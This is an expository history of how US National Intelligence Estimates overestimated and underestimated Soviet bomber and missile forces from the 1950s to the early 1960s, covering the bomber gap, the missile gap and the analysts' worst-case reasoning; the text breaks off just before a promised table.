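# Worst-Case Estimates of Soviet Military Power, from the Bomber Gap to Team B

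## How the United States estimated Soviet forces

For most of the Cold War, the United States government tried to estimate how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union had, how many more it would build, and what its leaders meant to do with them. The Soviet government published almost nothing about this, so American analysts relied on secret intelligence and a good deal of inference. Between 1954 and the mid-1980s their estimates were repeatedly wrong, usually too high but too low for several years in the 1960s. These errors fed public alarms, weapons programs and arguments over treaties.

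The agencies set out their joint view of a subject in a paper called a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). Walter Bedell Smith created the form in 1950, when he became Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), the official who headed the CIA and issued the estimates. NIEs on Soviet strategic forces (long-range nuclear bombers and missiles, and defenses against such weapons) soon came out about once a year. The CIA historian Donald Steury (1996) notes that the word "estimate" on the cover signaled that the contents were partly speculative.

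### Who wrote an estimate

Until 1973 the Office of National Estimates, a small office inside the CIA, drafted the estimates. A board of ten to fifteen senior people, many of them academics, headed the office. The board asked each agency to contribute on the subjects it knew best and combined the contributions into a draft. It then called in the agencies' representatives, typically majors, colonels and civilians of similar rank, to argue over the wording. Finally, the heads of the agencies met, with the DCI as chair, to approve the result.

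The estimate belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI). The other intelligence chiefs could not outvote him even if they all disagreed, and he could not make them agree. A chief who could not accept a passage recorded a dissent, often as a footnote, under his own title and with his reasons. Steury treats these footnotes as as much a part of the final judgment as the main text. Still, the DCI's view almost always appeared in the main text, so an agency that disagreed with him looked like an outlier whatever the merits of its position. In 1973 DCI William Colby abolished the Office of National Estimates and assigned each subject to a National Intelligence Officer, who borrowed drafters from the agencies. Agencies continued to record dissents under the new system.

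### Why the agencies disagreed

The agencies estimating Soviet forces had access to much the same material. They disagreed partly because of how they divided the work. Haines and Leggett (2001) recount in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Union, 1947-1991* that when the CIA began, the State Department and the armed services regarded political and military analysis as their own territory and left the CIA science and, increasingly, economics. So through most of the 1950s, Air Force officers supplied the figures on the Soviet air force, Navy officers supplied those on the Soviet navy, and the CIA edited what they sent.

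In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff describes a case where this arrangement broke down. Garthoff is a former CIA estimator who became an ambassador and then a Cold War historian. He is also a severe critic of Team B, a panel of outsiders who wrote a rival estimate in 1976 and accused the NIEs of complacency. His view of Team B may affect how he assigns blame.

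In January 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced a one-third cut in his armed forces and gave their current strength as 3,624,000 men. The American estimate was 4,325,000. Some CIA analysts thought Khrushchev might be telling the truth, and Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, ordered a new estimate. Each service sent in a new count of its Soviet counterpart, and the total was higher than before. When the CIA pressed the services to justify their numbers in detail, they often could not. The Air Force had concentrated on counting aircraft and the Navy on counting ships, and both had greatly overstated the number of men. The Army had a good idea of how many divisions existed but, outside East Germany, little evidence of how fully manned they were. It had assumed an average of 70 percent of full strength, but the real average was about half that. In May 1960 all the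 services accepted that Khrushchev's figure was "substantially correct."

The services had a stake in the estimates, though nobody in that episode had to be dishonest. Steury points out that a single fact in an NIE could matter a great deal to some institution's budget, apart from its importance to national policy. A large Soviet bomber force, for instance, was an argument for buying American aircraft. The political scientist Richard Betts, commenting on Garthoff's paper, thought that analysts rarely changed their conclusions on purpose to please policymakers. He thought they more often slanted the analysis without noticing, through their assumptions about how the world works. Garthoff rates the CIA as the agency least swayed by institutional interest. That is plausible, since the CIA was not buying bombers or missiles to match the Soviet ones, but one would also expect a CIA veteran to say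 so in a CIA publication.

Sometimes the evidence supported two readings. In August 1957 the Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based missile able to reach the United States. In 1958–59 the tests stopped for a long stretch. Analysts in the CIA, the Army and the Navy concluded that the missile had unsolved technical problems. Air Force analysts concluded that it had none and that the Soviet Union was already deploying it. Radar could not settle the question because it could reveal a missile's faults only in flight. By 1961 it was clear that the Air Force had been wrong.

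### The sources and their limits

The evidence changed far more over these years than the procedure did. American analysts first learned much about Soviet missiles from a few defectors and from German scientists whom the Soviet Union had put to work after the Second World War and later sent home. These sources could describe the projects and people they had known, but they did not know what had happened since they left, including how many missiles a factory had built.

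In 1954 and 1955, radar and other listening stations in Turkey began supplying the first substantial intelligence on the Soviet missile program, from tests at the Kapustin Yar range. Radar tracked the missiles in flight, so analysts could learn that a test had taken place and roughly how far and how fast the missile had gone. But radar aimed at a test range could not show how many missiles the Soviets had deployed, and a country can test a missile many times without deploying it.

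The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, began flying over Soviet territory in 1956. Its photographs gave CIA analysts a direct look at aircraft factories and airfields. But there were few flights, because each risked an international incident, and each covered only a strip of the country. An analyst who found no missile sites in the photographs could not say much about the places the plane had missed. The flights over the Soviet Union ended in May 1960, when Soviet air defenses shot down a U-2.

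Corona, the first American photographic satellite program, returned its first film that August and removed much of this difficulty. Satellites could photograph the whole country repeatedly. Launch sites for large missiles take a long time to build and are hard to hide from above, so analysts could count both finished sites and those under construction. They could not tell from a photograph of a launch site how accurate the missile was, what it was aimed at, or how many more sites the Soviets planned to build.

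Telemetry provided some of the information that photographs could not. Soviet missiles under test radioed measurements back to their designers, and American stations recorded the signals. Analysts used them to work out a missile's performance, including its range and the weight it could carry. They also used the signals, along with other evidence, to estimate accuracy, but those estimates were much less certain. Telemetry did not show how many missiles the Soviet Union would build.

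Spies contributed much less than these technical systems, with the notable exception of Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel working for the CIA. He passed on secret editions of the Soviet General Staff's theoretical journal, so a 1961 estimate could describe an argument among Soviet officers over whether a nuclear war would be short or drawn out. But the officers' arguments did not show what the political leaders had decided.

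According to Marchio, in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, the overwhelming share of attention and money for improving intelligence before 1970 went into collection of this kind, to fill gaps in what the United States could observe of Soviet strategic weapons. The agencies worked on the quality of analysis only intermittently, and they eventually gave up a systematic attempt to check the accuracy of their past assessments.

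### What exists, what will exist, what the leaders intend

Better cameras mainly helped analysts determine what forces the Soviet Union already had. Garthoff judges that from the early 1960s the NIEs were generally accurate on current forces, and that the later overestimates were in the projections.

A projection says what will exist in, say, five years. Sites already under construction supply part of the answer. For the rest, analysts had to suppose what Soviet planners would think they needed, which in the language of the estimates was a "requirement." Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could hit Western Europe but not the United States, show how much could hang on that supposition. Garthoff gives the successive forecasts of where the force would level off:

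| Date of estimate | Launchers expected | By when |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 250 | mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 275–300 | 1965–66 |
| September 1961 | 350–450 | 1962–63 |
| July 1962 | 550–650 | 1965 |
| March 1963 | 700–750 | mid-1964 |

The true peak was 709 launchers. The last forecast was close to this mostly because the estimators were counting again, with about 600 launchers complete by then and another 75 under construction. In 1960, when they had to rely on an estimate of Soviet requirements, the true peak was nearly three times their forecast.

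Garthoff attributes the trouble mainly to mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary reasons, or sets priorities, as one's own side does, rather than to missing information. American planners cared most about weapons that could cross between the two countries, and they called Soviet bombers and missiles meant for targets in Europe, Asia and nearby seas "peripheral forces." Soviet planners, who had American and NATO nuclear forces stationed close to their borders, did not consider those regions peripheral. As late as October 1963, the drafters of the annual estimate admitted to "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale" for building so many of these bombers and missiles.

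CIA analysts also found in 1982 that the NIEs had consistently forecast faster modernization of Soviet strategic forces since the mid-1970s than took place. The forecast for any one missile or bomber could look reasonable, but together the forecasts required a massive rise in Soviet military spending, which was highly unlikely. The analysts were confident that the total was too high, but they could not tell which programs the Soviet Union would trim and so did not know which forecasts to correct. By 1986 they had devised a statistical method, based on thousands of simulated outcomes, that would have lowered the total. The head of the CIA's Soviet office proposed a footnote explaining the problem in that year's NIE, but the NIE did not include it.

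Leaders' intentions are harder still to estimate, because even a perfect count of their weapons can leave them unclear. In April 1950, shortly before the first NIEs, CIA analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, but added that this would not necessarily lead it to attack. The military intelligence offices and the State Department's intelligence bureau accepted the number but disputed the conclusion about an attack. Two months later, under pressure, the CIA removed that conclusion from its forecast.

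The main text of a February 1960 NIE described Soviet forces as intended primarily to deter attack. The Air Force intelligence chief dissented, arguing that they were as likely to be meant for "outright military conquest" as for anything else. Similar Air Force dissents appeared in most NIEs on the subject for the next thirty years. Neither side had concrete intelligence about Soviet intentions, and Garthoff notes that communist ideology could be used to support either view.

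Betts distinguishes policy intentions, the motives behind Soviet arms, from strategic intentions, how the Soviet military would fight a war if one came. He thinks intelligence agencies could not resolve policy intentions, but he considers strategic intentions a proper subject for analysts, along with what Soviet forces could do. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, went further and called the attempt to assess Soviet intentions the biggest trap in writing NIEs. Estimators probably could not have avoided it altogether. Anyone who wrote down a requirement of 250 missiles had to have some view of what the missiles were for, so the five-year forecast included a judgment about intentions even if no one stated it.

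### Why analysts leaned toward the worst case

A best estimate is the value or range an analyst thinks most likely, with no margin added for safety. Worst-casing means reporting or planning on the most dangerous possibility the evidence allows. According to Garthoff, the National Intelligence Estimates contained both. Analysts thought it prudent to lean toward the worst plausible case, because underestimating the gravest threat could bring disaster and defeat, while overestimating it would, they believed, bring only "over insurance." It was up to policymakers to choose between preparing for the most likely threat and preparing for the most dangerous one, but no one ever put that choice to them directly, and intelligence officers sometimes made it for them by hedging. A reader given a hedged number cannot tell how much of it is based on evidence and how much is added margin.

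Between 1946 and 1952, a series of estimates described what Soviet forces could do in an attack on the West, usually set a year and a half to two years ahead, without addressing how likely the attack was. As the years passed, the estimates moved the date later. In August 1950, CIA analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 atomic bombs it could use against the United States, when it had no stockpile of ready weapons.

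Garthoff adds that the estimators treated Soviet plans as fixed facts to be discovered. They rarely considered that Soviet programs might be partly a response to American ones, including American programs that earlier estimates had helped to justify. He attributes this partly to a habit of seeing Soviet aims as mainly offensive.

His explanation carries weight because he knew the work from the inside, but it is still one participant's reading of his colleagues' motives, and the errors he lists from the 1950s include both overestimates and underestimates. American analysts overestimated the growth of the Soviet submarine fleet and expected aircraft carriers in numbers that never appeared. They also underestimated Soviet medium bombers, uranium production and the growth of military spending. Individual cases are needed to judge how much of the record worst-casing explains and how much mirror-imaging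 does. Troop numbers are hard to reconcile with the insurance theory. The Soviet armed forces grew from under 4 million men in 1948 to nearly 6 million in 1952–53, while the American estimate never rose above 4.5 million. Analysts determined to assume the worst are unlikely to have missed more than a million Soviet soldiers during the Korean War.

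## The bomber gap, 1954–1958

The analysts erred in the other direction on bombers. The "bomber gap" was the belief, widespread in Washington from 1955, that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in heavy bombers, which could fly from one country to the other and back. The Soviet air force had no heavy bombers in the early 1950s. Its main long-range aircraft, the Tu-4, was a copy of the American B-29 of the Second World War and could barely reach North America even on a one-way flight.

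American analysts assumed that the Soviets would go on to build a heavy bomber and questioned only when. According to Steury, in the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the analysts expected Soviet designers to repeat the American sequence, from the B-29 through something like the giant B-36 to a jet like the B-52. On that schedule, the Soviets would be mass-producing jet heavy bombers by the end of the decade. A 1954 NIE forecast that they would have about 100 by mid-1959.

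### From ten aircraft to 800

On May Day 1954 a single four-engine jet bomber flew over Moscow with nine smaller jet bombers, as the analysts behind the CIA's *May Day Parade* (1954) recorded. This was the M-4, which Western analysts named the Bison. In April 1955 observers watching rehearsals for the next parade saw as many as ten Bisons in the air at once. The agencies had not expected series production to begin until the third quarter of that year. The CIA's *May Day* (1955), a briefing for the National Security Council, preserves the Air Force's hurried recalculation:

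1. Some aircraft are always on the ground, so if ten were flying, at least 17 must exist.
2. For 17 to exist by April 1955, series production must have begun in August 1954, a year earlier than the agencies had thought.
3. Output would now climb. Soviet factories would have built 55 Bisons by the end of 1955 and 247 by the end of 1957, when production would peak at 13 a month.

The third step added most of the aircraft and had the least evidence behind it. Seventeen bombers in nine months is about two a month, but reaching 247 required an average of eight a month through 1956 and 1957. An analyst forecasting that rise has to assume how much factory space the Soviets will give the bomber and how fast the workers will speed up with practice (the "learning rate"). The briefers gave the council the totals without stating either assumption.

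The rehearsals also revealed a second heavy bomber, a propeller-driven aircraft later known as the Bear. The briefers were "at a loss" to explain why anyone would build it alongside a jet. They thought the Soviet air force more urgently needed a tanker, an aircraft that refuels others in flight. The Bear became the mainstay of the Soviet heavy bomber force for the rest of the Cold War.

The news quickly became public. In *Memorandum for Lt. General C. P. Cabell from Nelson A. Rockefeller*, Rockefeller, then an adviser to President Eisenhower, passed on a group of officials' advice that the Air Force tell the congressional committees and then issue a statement at once. The officials thought the administration would be embarrassed if Congress and the public heard some other way. In May an American general told an audience that "we have been underestimating the Russians," according to a report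 in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers.

In March 1956 U.S. intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears in operational units, and they expected it to have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. Much of this increase came from two assumptions, which both appear in the National Intelligence Estimate that Steury reprints. The first was that the bomber force, which had about 1,145 aircraft, including 760 aging Tu-4s, would not shrink. The analysts saw no sign that the Soviets would disband any units, so they assumed that newer types would fill them.

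The second supposition was that Soviet leaders would consider it essential to be able to attack American nuclear forces, would have to rely mainly on aircraft to do it, and would therefore build long-range bombers in quantity. In a foreword, the estimators admitted that this was a judgment about requirements. They also warned that the Soviet Union might choose to concentrate on missiles, and that they could not say "with confidence" that the forecast force would exist. But in the conclusions, a page later, they wrote that the Soviet Union "will have" some 400 Bisons and 300 Bears.

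Allen Dulles, the DCI, presented the same total to a congressional committee under Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force. His prepared presentation, the CIA's *Communist Bloc Air Capabilities Through Mid-1959* (1956), estimated that the Soviet Union had about 90 heavy bombers in service and would have 700 by mid-1959. The following January, the agencies extended the forecast to mid-1960, predicting 800 bombers, of which 500 would be Bisons and 300 Bears. The Army's intelligence chief refused to concur.

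The tanker forecast was even further off. The Soviet Union had a large and growing force of Badgers, twin-engine jet medium bombers whose numbers American analysts were underestimating. Badgers needed refueling in the air to attack most of the United States and return. In 1954, Garthoff reports, the agencies forecast 850 tankers by 1959, although the Soviet air force had no experience with aerial refueling. In 1956 they still expected 350 to 400 by 1960–61. The Soviet Union acquired about 70. Here too, analysts relied on a supposed Soviet need where they lacked evidence. In March 1956 they saw no sign that Soviet refueling had gone beyond experiments or that anyone was designing a new tanker, but they still judged that by 1959 the Soviets could have all the refueling capability they needed to attack the United States.

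### Did the same bombers fly past twice?

The best-known account attributes the bomber gap to a Soviet trick. At the Aviation Day show near Moscow in July 1955, ten Bison bombers supposedly flew past the reviewing stand, circled out of sight and returned in a different formation. Foreign observers counted at least 20, and American analysts, allowing for aircraft on the ground, inferred that there were up to 40.

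The evidence for this is thin. Steury says only that these "appear to have been" the same aircraft, and he cites Lawrence Freedman's history of American estimates rather than a Soviet record or an observer's report. He adds that the ten were probably all the Bisons in existence. But according to the CIA's *May Day Fly-By Rained Out* (1955), rehearsal photographs had already established by early May that there were at least 13. Accounts also differ. On the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), ten Bears and Bisons passed the stand six times.

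The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception*, an NIE of May 1957, judged it unlikely that a Soviet hoax had led American intelligence to overcount existing bombers. The Soviets had passed up easy ways to inflate the count and had let out evidence that lowered it. The main text does not mention a repeated flypast, but the details of the examination are in a restricted annex.

Even if the story is true, the trick cannot have started the bomber gap. The Air Force made its projection of 247 Bisons in April 1955, three months before the air show, from rehearsals for a May Day parade that rain later canceled. On 26 April 1956, observers saw 22 Bisons and 12 Bears in the air together, a count that could not have been a hoax, according to the deception study. So any exaggeration of the existing force in July 1955 came to a few dozen aircraft at most, while the forecast was wrong by hundreds.

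### Counting from the factory

When U-2 flights began in the summer of 1956, the Air Force claimed that the Soviets had almost 100 Bison bombers. In July, U-2s photographed nine long-range bomber bases, and interpreters found no Bisons at any of them. Dulles later called the pictures "million-dollar" photography. The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* says the interpreters ended the controversy.

The U-2 flights found no Bisons at nine bases where a large force would be expected. This did not prove that there were none, since observers had seen 22 flying in April. The agencies lowered their count of bombers already built, to about 40 of each type as of July 1956. They did not lower their forecast, and the figure of 800 dates from after the flights.

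The CIA's deception study stated that an error in the count of existing Soviet bombers would have only a slight effect on its forecast for 1960. A better count would therefore do little to correct the forecast, which apparently did not trouble the analysts much. They had almost no direct evidence of Soviet plans, so they relied on "general principles": the Soviets needed a powerful intercontinental force, would have to depend on bombers for some years, and would therefore build them. The analysts conceded that they might be deceiving themselves.

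The CIA at first accepted the Air Force's projections of Soviet bomber strength. Its analysts later lowered the estimates by checking them against production. They tracked deliveries to bomber units and estimated monthly output at the factories, including Plant 23, which built the Bison. Garthoff credits this work, which drew on U-2 photographs and other technical intelligence, with deflating the bomber gap by 1958.

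By the spring of 1957, Soviet bomber numbers were clearly falling short of the previous summer's forecast, which had put about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears in operational units by mid-1957. In the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), Sherman Kent, the head of the Office of National Estimates, wrote that he now thought there were 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears. He noted that observed deliveries gave only a minimum, and that there were inconclusive signs of Bison production picking up. But to have 500 Bisons by mid-1960, the Soviets would have had to add more than 12 a month for three years, and they had put only about 40 into service since 1954.

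Kent agreed that this called the figure of 800 into question, but his board advised against correcting it at once. The members thought the agencies could probably agree on an interim count of fewer than 50 of each type. The size of the future force mattered more, and they wanted several more months of evidence on that. They also did not want to revise the bomber figures apart from the rest of the annual estimate, so they proposed starting work on that estimate about a month early.

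In August the director of the U-2 project was still hearing that the bomber production figures were unreliable, but nobody had told him why. In the CIA's *Current Interest in Heavy Bomber Production* (1957), he asked for a half-page list of targets to support a request for more flights.

The agencies approved the new annual estimate, the CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (1957), on 12 November. The president's son, a White House aide, later compared it with the 1958 estimate in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. In 1957 the estimators acknowledged that production of both bombers had fallen short of the 1956 estimate. In 1958 they concluded that the Soviets had probably decided, within the past year or so, not to build up rapidly with the existing models.

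| Date | Heavy bombers believed to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | one Bison seen | about 100 jets by mid-1959 |
| April 1955 | at least 17 Bisons | 247 Bisons built by end of 1957 |
| March 1956 | about 75 in units | 700 by mid-1959 |
| January 1957 | about 80 built (as of July 1956) | 800 by mid-1960 |
| May 1957 | 65–85 in units | 800 in doubt |
| 1958 | | no rapid buildup |

Garthoff puts the largest force the Soviet Union ever fielded at 150 heavy bombers, plus 50 more equipped as tankers. In August 1962 the CIA and the other agencies made a similar estimate of 170 to 200 heavy bombers and tankers, including 100 to 120 Bisons. Steury says the Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons, so either the 1962 estimate was still slightly high or his figure is slightly low.

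### The effect on American bombers

According to the CIA's account of the U-2 flights, the photographs enabled the White House to refuse Air Force requests for additional B-52s to "catch up" with the Soviets. The White House could not tell Congress why, because the U-2 was secret. When the CIA began issuing lower Bison figures in November 1956, some members of Congress suspected manipulation, suggesting that either the Air Force had inflated the earlier figures to get more funding or the White House had ordered the new ones reduced to save money.

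The secrecy also hampered the CIA. Its Office of Security limited clearance for the photographs to people in particular posts and kept U-2 information out of the agency's publications. Many analysts working on Soviet forces therefore never saw some of the best evidence, which may be one reason the forecast took so long to fall.

It is harder to say how many bombers the scare added before the refusal. Popular accounts probably overstate its effect when they credit it with much of the growth of the American bomber fleet, which eventually passed 2,500 aircraft. The fleet consisted largely of B-47 medium bombers, which the Air Force began deploying in 1953, before anyone in the West had seen a Bison. The scare also gave a better argument to people who already wanted more bombers. Arms Control Wonk notes that in 1948 a presidential commission asked for 120 more bombers than President Truman thought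 advisable, although it dates the strongest push for faster production to the months after the 1955 air show.

### Why the Soviet Union built so few

Steury gives three reasons. The Soviet air force had traditionally supported armies and was more interested in targets in Europe and Asia than in North America. Soviet leaders apparently never considered the Bison a satisfactory aircraft. By the late 1950s at the latest, they had decided to concentrate on ICBMs. Steury cites no Soviet document for any of these reasons, and he qualifies the second with "apparently."

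American records from the time give the first two some support. The CIA's *1957 Soviet May Day Air Demonstration* (1957) lists 45 Badgers, 10 Bisons and 9 Bears in the fly-by. That month Kent also remarked on the continuing high rate of Badger production. Soviet factories could evidently build jet bombers in large numbers, but most of them were suited to targets closer to the Soviet Union.

American analysts also lowered their estimate of the Bison's range as they learned more about it. In April 1955 the CIA briefers thought it could fly from Siberia, attack targets as far away as Santa Barbara and Duluth, and return without refueling. In his presentation a year later, Dulles said it would need to refuel once from a tanker on the way to reach Los Angeles and Detroit, which are about as far. If the later estimate was more accurate, several hundred Bisons would also have needed a large tanker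 fleet, which the Soviet Union had hardly begun to build.

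## The missile gap, 1957–1961

The "missile gap" was the belief that the Soviet Union was building ICBMs much faster than the United States and would soon have several times as many. It spread in Washington from late 1957, as the evidence for a bomber gap was weakening, and lasted until September 1961, although the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers in the middle of that year.

The earliest forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have operational ICBMs were nearly right. According to Garthoff, the NIEs of October 1954 to March 1957, written before the missile had flown, all forecast the first ones for 1960 or 1961. Parkinson and Potter count four launchers by mid-1960 in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history declassified in 2011. Forecasts made after the missile's first flight were less accurate.

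### How Sputnik moved the date

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful ICBM test. Within a month American intelligence agencies concluded that there had probably been two tests, on 21 August and 7 September, according to the National Security Archive's *Evaluation of Evidence Concerning Soviet ICBM Flight Tests* (1957). In October and November Soviet crews launched the first artificial satellites, Sputnik I and II, from the same range, at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. By 11 December the agencies had moved up their estimate of when the first Soviet ICBMs would be operational to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957).

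The CIA's special NIE *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) relied on evidence from four launches, two of which carried satellites. It judged that all four rockets probably shared the same first and second stages, so it counted the satellite launches as progress toward a weapon. The Joint Staff's intelligence deputy disagreed, because he thought the August and September firings were mainly rehearsals for Sputnik and that real ICBM testing had not begun. The estimate acknowledged that a satellite can tolerate guidance errors that would be unacceptable in a missile. It predicted that the ICBM would need 20 to 50 test flights, at a rate of up to three or four a month.

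They then forecast how the force would grow:

- Up to 10 prototype missiles, with trained crews at finished launch sites, between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The drafters called this a "first operational capability."
- 100 missiles about a year later, so between mid-1959 and mid-1960.
- 500 missiles two or at most three years after the first operational date, so between mid-1960 and mid-1962.

Garthoff summarizes this estimate as 100 missiles by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. He gives the earliest date for the 100 and leaves a year off the range for the 500.

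The drafters chose the number 500 arbitrarily and had no evidence that the Soviet Union was planning such a force. They wanted to know whether the Soviet economy could support one. They assumed that there would be 50 launch complexes and that factories would take 10 to 14 months to reach a peak of 40 missiles a month. The launch system would cost the equivalent of $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion, depending mainly on how well the sites could withstand a nuclear blast. The drafters concluded that the Soviet Union could afford it.

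That calculation showed only that 500 missiles were possible. The drafters also judged that the program had "an extremely high priority," perhaps amounting to a crash effort, and that Soviet leaders would build a substantial force as fast as they could. They reasoned that Soviet planners must see large military and political advantages in being first. As with the bombers, they assumed a Soviet need for the weapons and so treated a calculation of what was feasible almost as a forecast.

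Eisenhower had received a similar warning in November 1957 from a panel of outside experts first chaired by H. Rowan Gaither. The Gaither report warned that American bombers would soon be exposed to a surprise missile attack. *Memorandum From Briber to Killian* records the reaction of the chemist George Kistiakowsky, later Eisenhower's science adviser, to an NIE that credited the Soviets with ten missiles in 1959. Kistiakowsky thought this gave too conservative an impression and expected close to 100 by the end of that year. He agreed with the forecast of 500 in 1961–62, when the United States would have 100 missiles on unprotected bases and no working radar warning system. Briber noted that this critical period roughly matched the one in the Gaither report. The agreement is weak confirmation, since nobody in late 1957 had direct evidence of a Soviet ICBM launch site outside the test range.

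### The pause in testing

Soviet test firings then fell well behind the rate the Americans had expected. The CIA memorandum *Recent National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet ICBM Capabilities* (February 1959) traces how the estimators responded. By May 1958 they had seen only three more successful long-range firings and one more satellite, so they pushed their estimate of the first operational date back by about six months, to some time in 1959. In November they kept that estimate despite the lack of firings. They cited the success of earlier launches and Soviet skill with shorter-range missiles, and they increasingly suspected that Soviet engineers tested missiles differently than Americans had expected.

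In December they added that a considerable force might already exist if the Soviets relied heavily on testing components and needed few long flights, though they thought this unlikely. The suspicion about Soviet testing methods was reasonable, but it made the forecast hard to correct. A shortage of tests had been evidence of delay in May, but by November it could also be evidence of an unfamiliar method, so the number of tests was no longer much of a guide to how close the missile was to service.

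The memorandum complicates Garthoff's account, in which the CIA took the pause as a sign of technical trouble and only the Air Force took it as a sign that the weapon was finished. The CIA accepted each revision, and in February 1959 it still considered the 1959 date generally valid.

A launch complex took 18 to 24 months to prepare, and the missile was so bulky that its sites needed rail spurs. If the Air Force was right that the missile was finished and the Soviets were already deploying it, there should have been large construction projects along the railways and missile crews in training. Repeated photographs of those railways would have largely settled the matter, but Eisenhower stopped the U-2 flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

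Technical problems would have left different signs, such as failures on the launch pad, canceled launches and design changes once testing resumed. Allen Dulles told senators in January 1960 that roughly 20 percent of Soviet ICBM tests failed after launch, but that the CIA did not know how many failed before launch. A source at Tyuratam could have reported those earlier failures.

The missile may also have worked, but Soviet leaders did not want many of them. An absence of launch sites would fit this explanation as well as technical trouble. A second, smaller ICBM on the test range would have been a better clue, but analysts saw no sign of one until late 1960.

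The later record supports this explanation better than either of the original readings. By Dulles's count, 15 of the 21 successful long-range firings up to January 1960 were in 1959, so the missile was working well once the pause ended. In the CIA's June 1961 NIE, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, the estimators saw no particular difficulties in Soviet ICBM development "at least until recently." That September they called the missile powerful and reliable but probably too cumbersome to deploy on a large scale. They believed Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to field only a few and press ahead with a successor.

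Garthoff nevertheless treats the pause as evidence of unresolved problems, and Bird and Bird cite a report that senior Soviet generals considered the first version unsuccessful. These accounts may be compatible, since the missile could be a good rocket but still a poor weapon. The SS-6, as American analysts called it, weighed about 500,000 pounds, and its supercooled fuel could not stay in the tanks for long.

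### Khrushchev's bluff and American politics

On 5 February 1959 Khrushchev declared that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles." CIA analysts had found little new evidence of Soviet ICBM development that winter. In June, after studying Soviet statements about rockets, they accepted Khrushchev's claim as fact.

American analysts had some reason to take Khrushchev seriously. The December 1957 estimate had noted that past Soviet announcements of this kind generally reflected actual performance or assured capability. But his claim led them to accept that the Soviets were producing ICBMs on a large scale, without knowing how many missiles any factory was making. In August 1960 the Army's intelligence chief was still objecting that there was no evidence of more ICBMs than the test program needed.

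By then the agencies had given up the idea of a crash program. In August 1959 a panel of engineers and officers under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft reviewed the evidence for Dulles. The panel had expected 20 to 30 more tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but there were only 15. It concluded that the Soviets were working at a "deliberate" pace and would deploy no more than 400 to 500 missiles, which could be ready by late 1962. This ceiling was close to the number the 1957 estimators had chosen arbitrarily, even though the panel rejected their view of how urgently the Soviets were building missiles.

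The change in approach caused a political fight. In 1959 the Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviets could soon have a three-to-one advantage in missiles. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no missile gap. He explained that the agencies now considered what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. A week later Senator Lyndon Johnson summoned Dulles to a joint hearing to explain why the "yardstick" had changed. Dulles answered that the new estimate was also based on more evidence.

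Both men had a point. The agencies had more data on missile tests but no direct evidence of how many missiles the Soviets meant to deploy. It was better to ask what the Soviets were likely to build than what their economy could support, but answering that question required judging Soviet intentions, which the evidence could not settle.

Air Force generals publicly challenged Eisenhower's defense policy. Parkinson and Potter name Johnson, Stuart Symington, Henry Jackson and John F. Kennedy among the senators who supported them. Kennedy then made the missile gap an issue in his successful 1960 campaign for president. His claim was wrong, as the later count of four launchers showed, but the secret estimates gave it some support because the CIA was also overestimating the Soviet missile force. In August 1960 Dulles's own preferred forecast was 400 launchers by mid-1963.

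Bird and Bird think the gap favored the United States by 1961 and probably as early as 1959, when the first American ICBM unit entered service. They also say the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programs at once. In the spring of 1963, Kennedy asked his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, for a history of how the mistake came about.

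### Forecasting a force that nobody could find

In February 1960 the agencies began counting missiles on launchers, a better measure than total missiles because a missile without a launcher could not be fired. They based the low end of their forecast on the assumed output of one factory and the high end on that of two. The Army and Navy preferred the low end. The Air Force expected still more from 1962 onward, because it thought the Soviets wanted decisive military superiority.

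After his rough treatment in the Senate, Dulles ordered a search of the evidence for launch sites. The Air Force kept its own list of suspected sites and had briefed the other agencies without sharing the data behind it. The Air Force colonel who chaired the interagency missile committee had to request a written version from his own service. A working group eventually assessed about 95 locations. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam, rated none probable and four possible, could not decide on 12, and rated the rest doubtful or negative.

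Roland Inlow, the head of the CIA's missile branch, thought that deploying 500 missiles on the forecast schedule would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. That much activity should have left signs even in areas the U-2 had not photographed. The Air Force replied, in effect, that American intelligence collection had missed them.

The next NIE, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, was issued in August 1960 and is preserved by the State Department. Its main text held that there was too little direct evidence to establish the size of the program. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the evidence was negative, and that setting it aside as insufficient led to unrealistic overestimates. This was the best argument in the dispute, because the value of a failed search depends on how likely it was to find something, and a force of several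 hundred large, rail-served missiles should have been hard to miss completely.

The estimators also calculated how many missiles the Soviets would need to cripple American bomber bases, but the answers varied too much with the assumptions to be useful for predicting Soviet goals. In the end they drew up three illustrative programs, and each agency chose the one it found most plausible. The estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes.

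The table shows how the forecasts changed. The August 1960 figures for 1961 come from a CIA briefing of May 1961, and the actual figures for mid-1961 and mid-1963 come from Parkinson and Potter.

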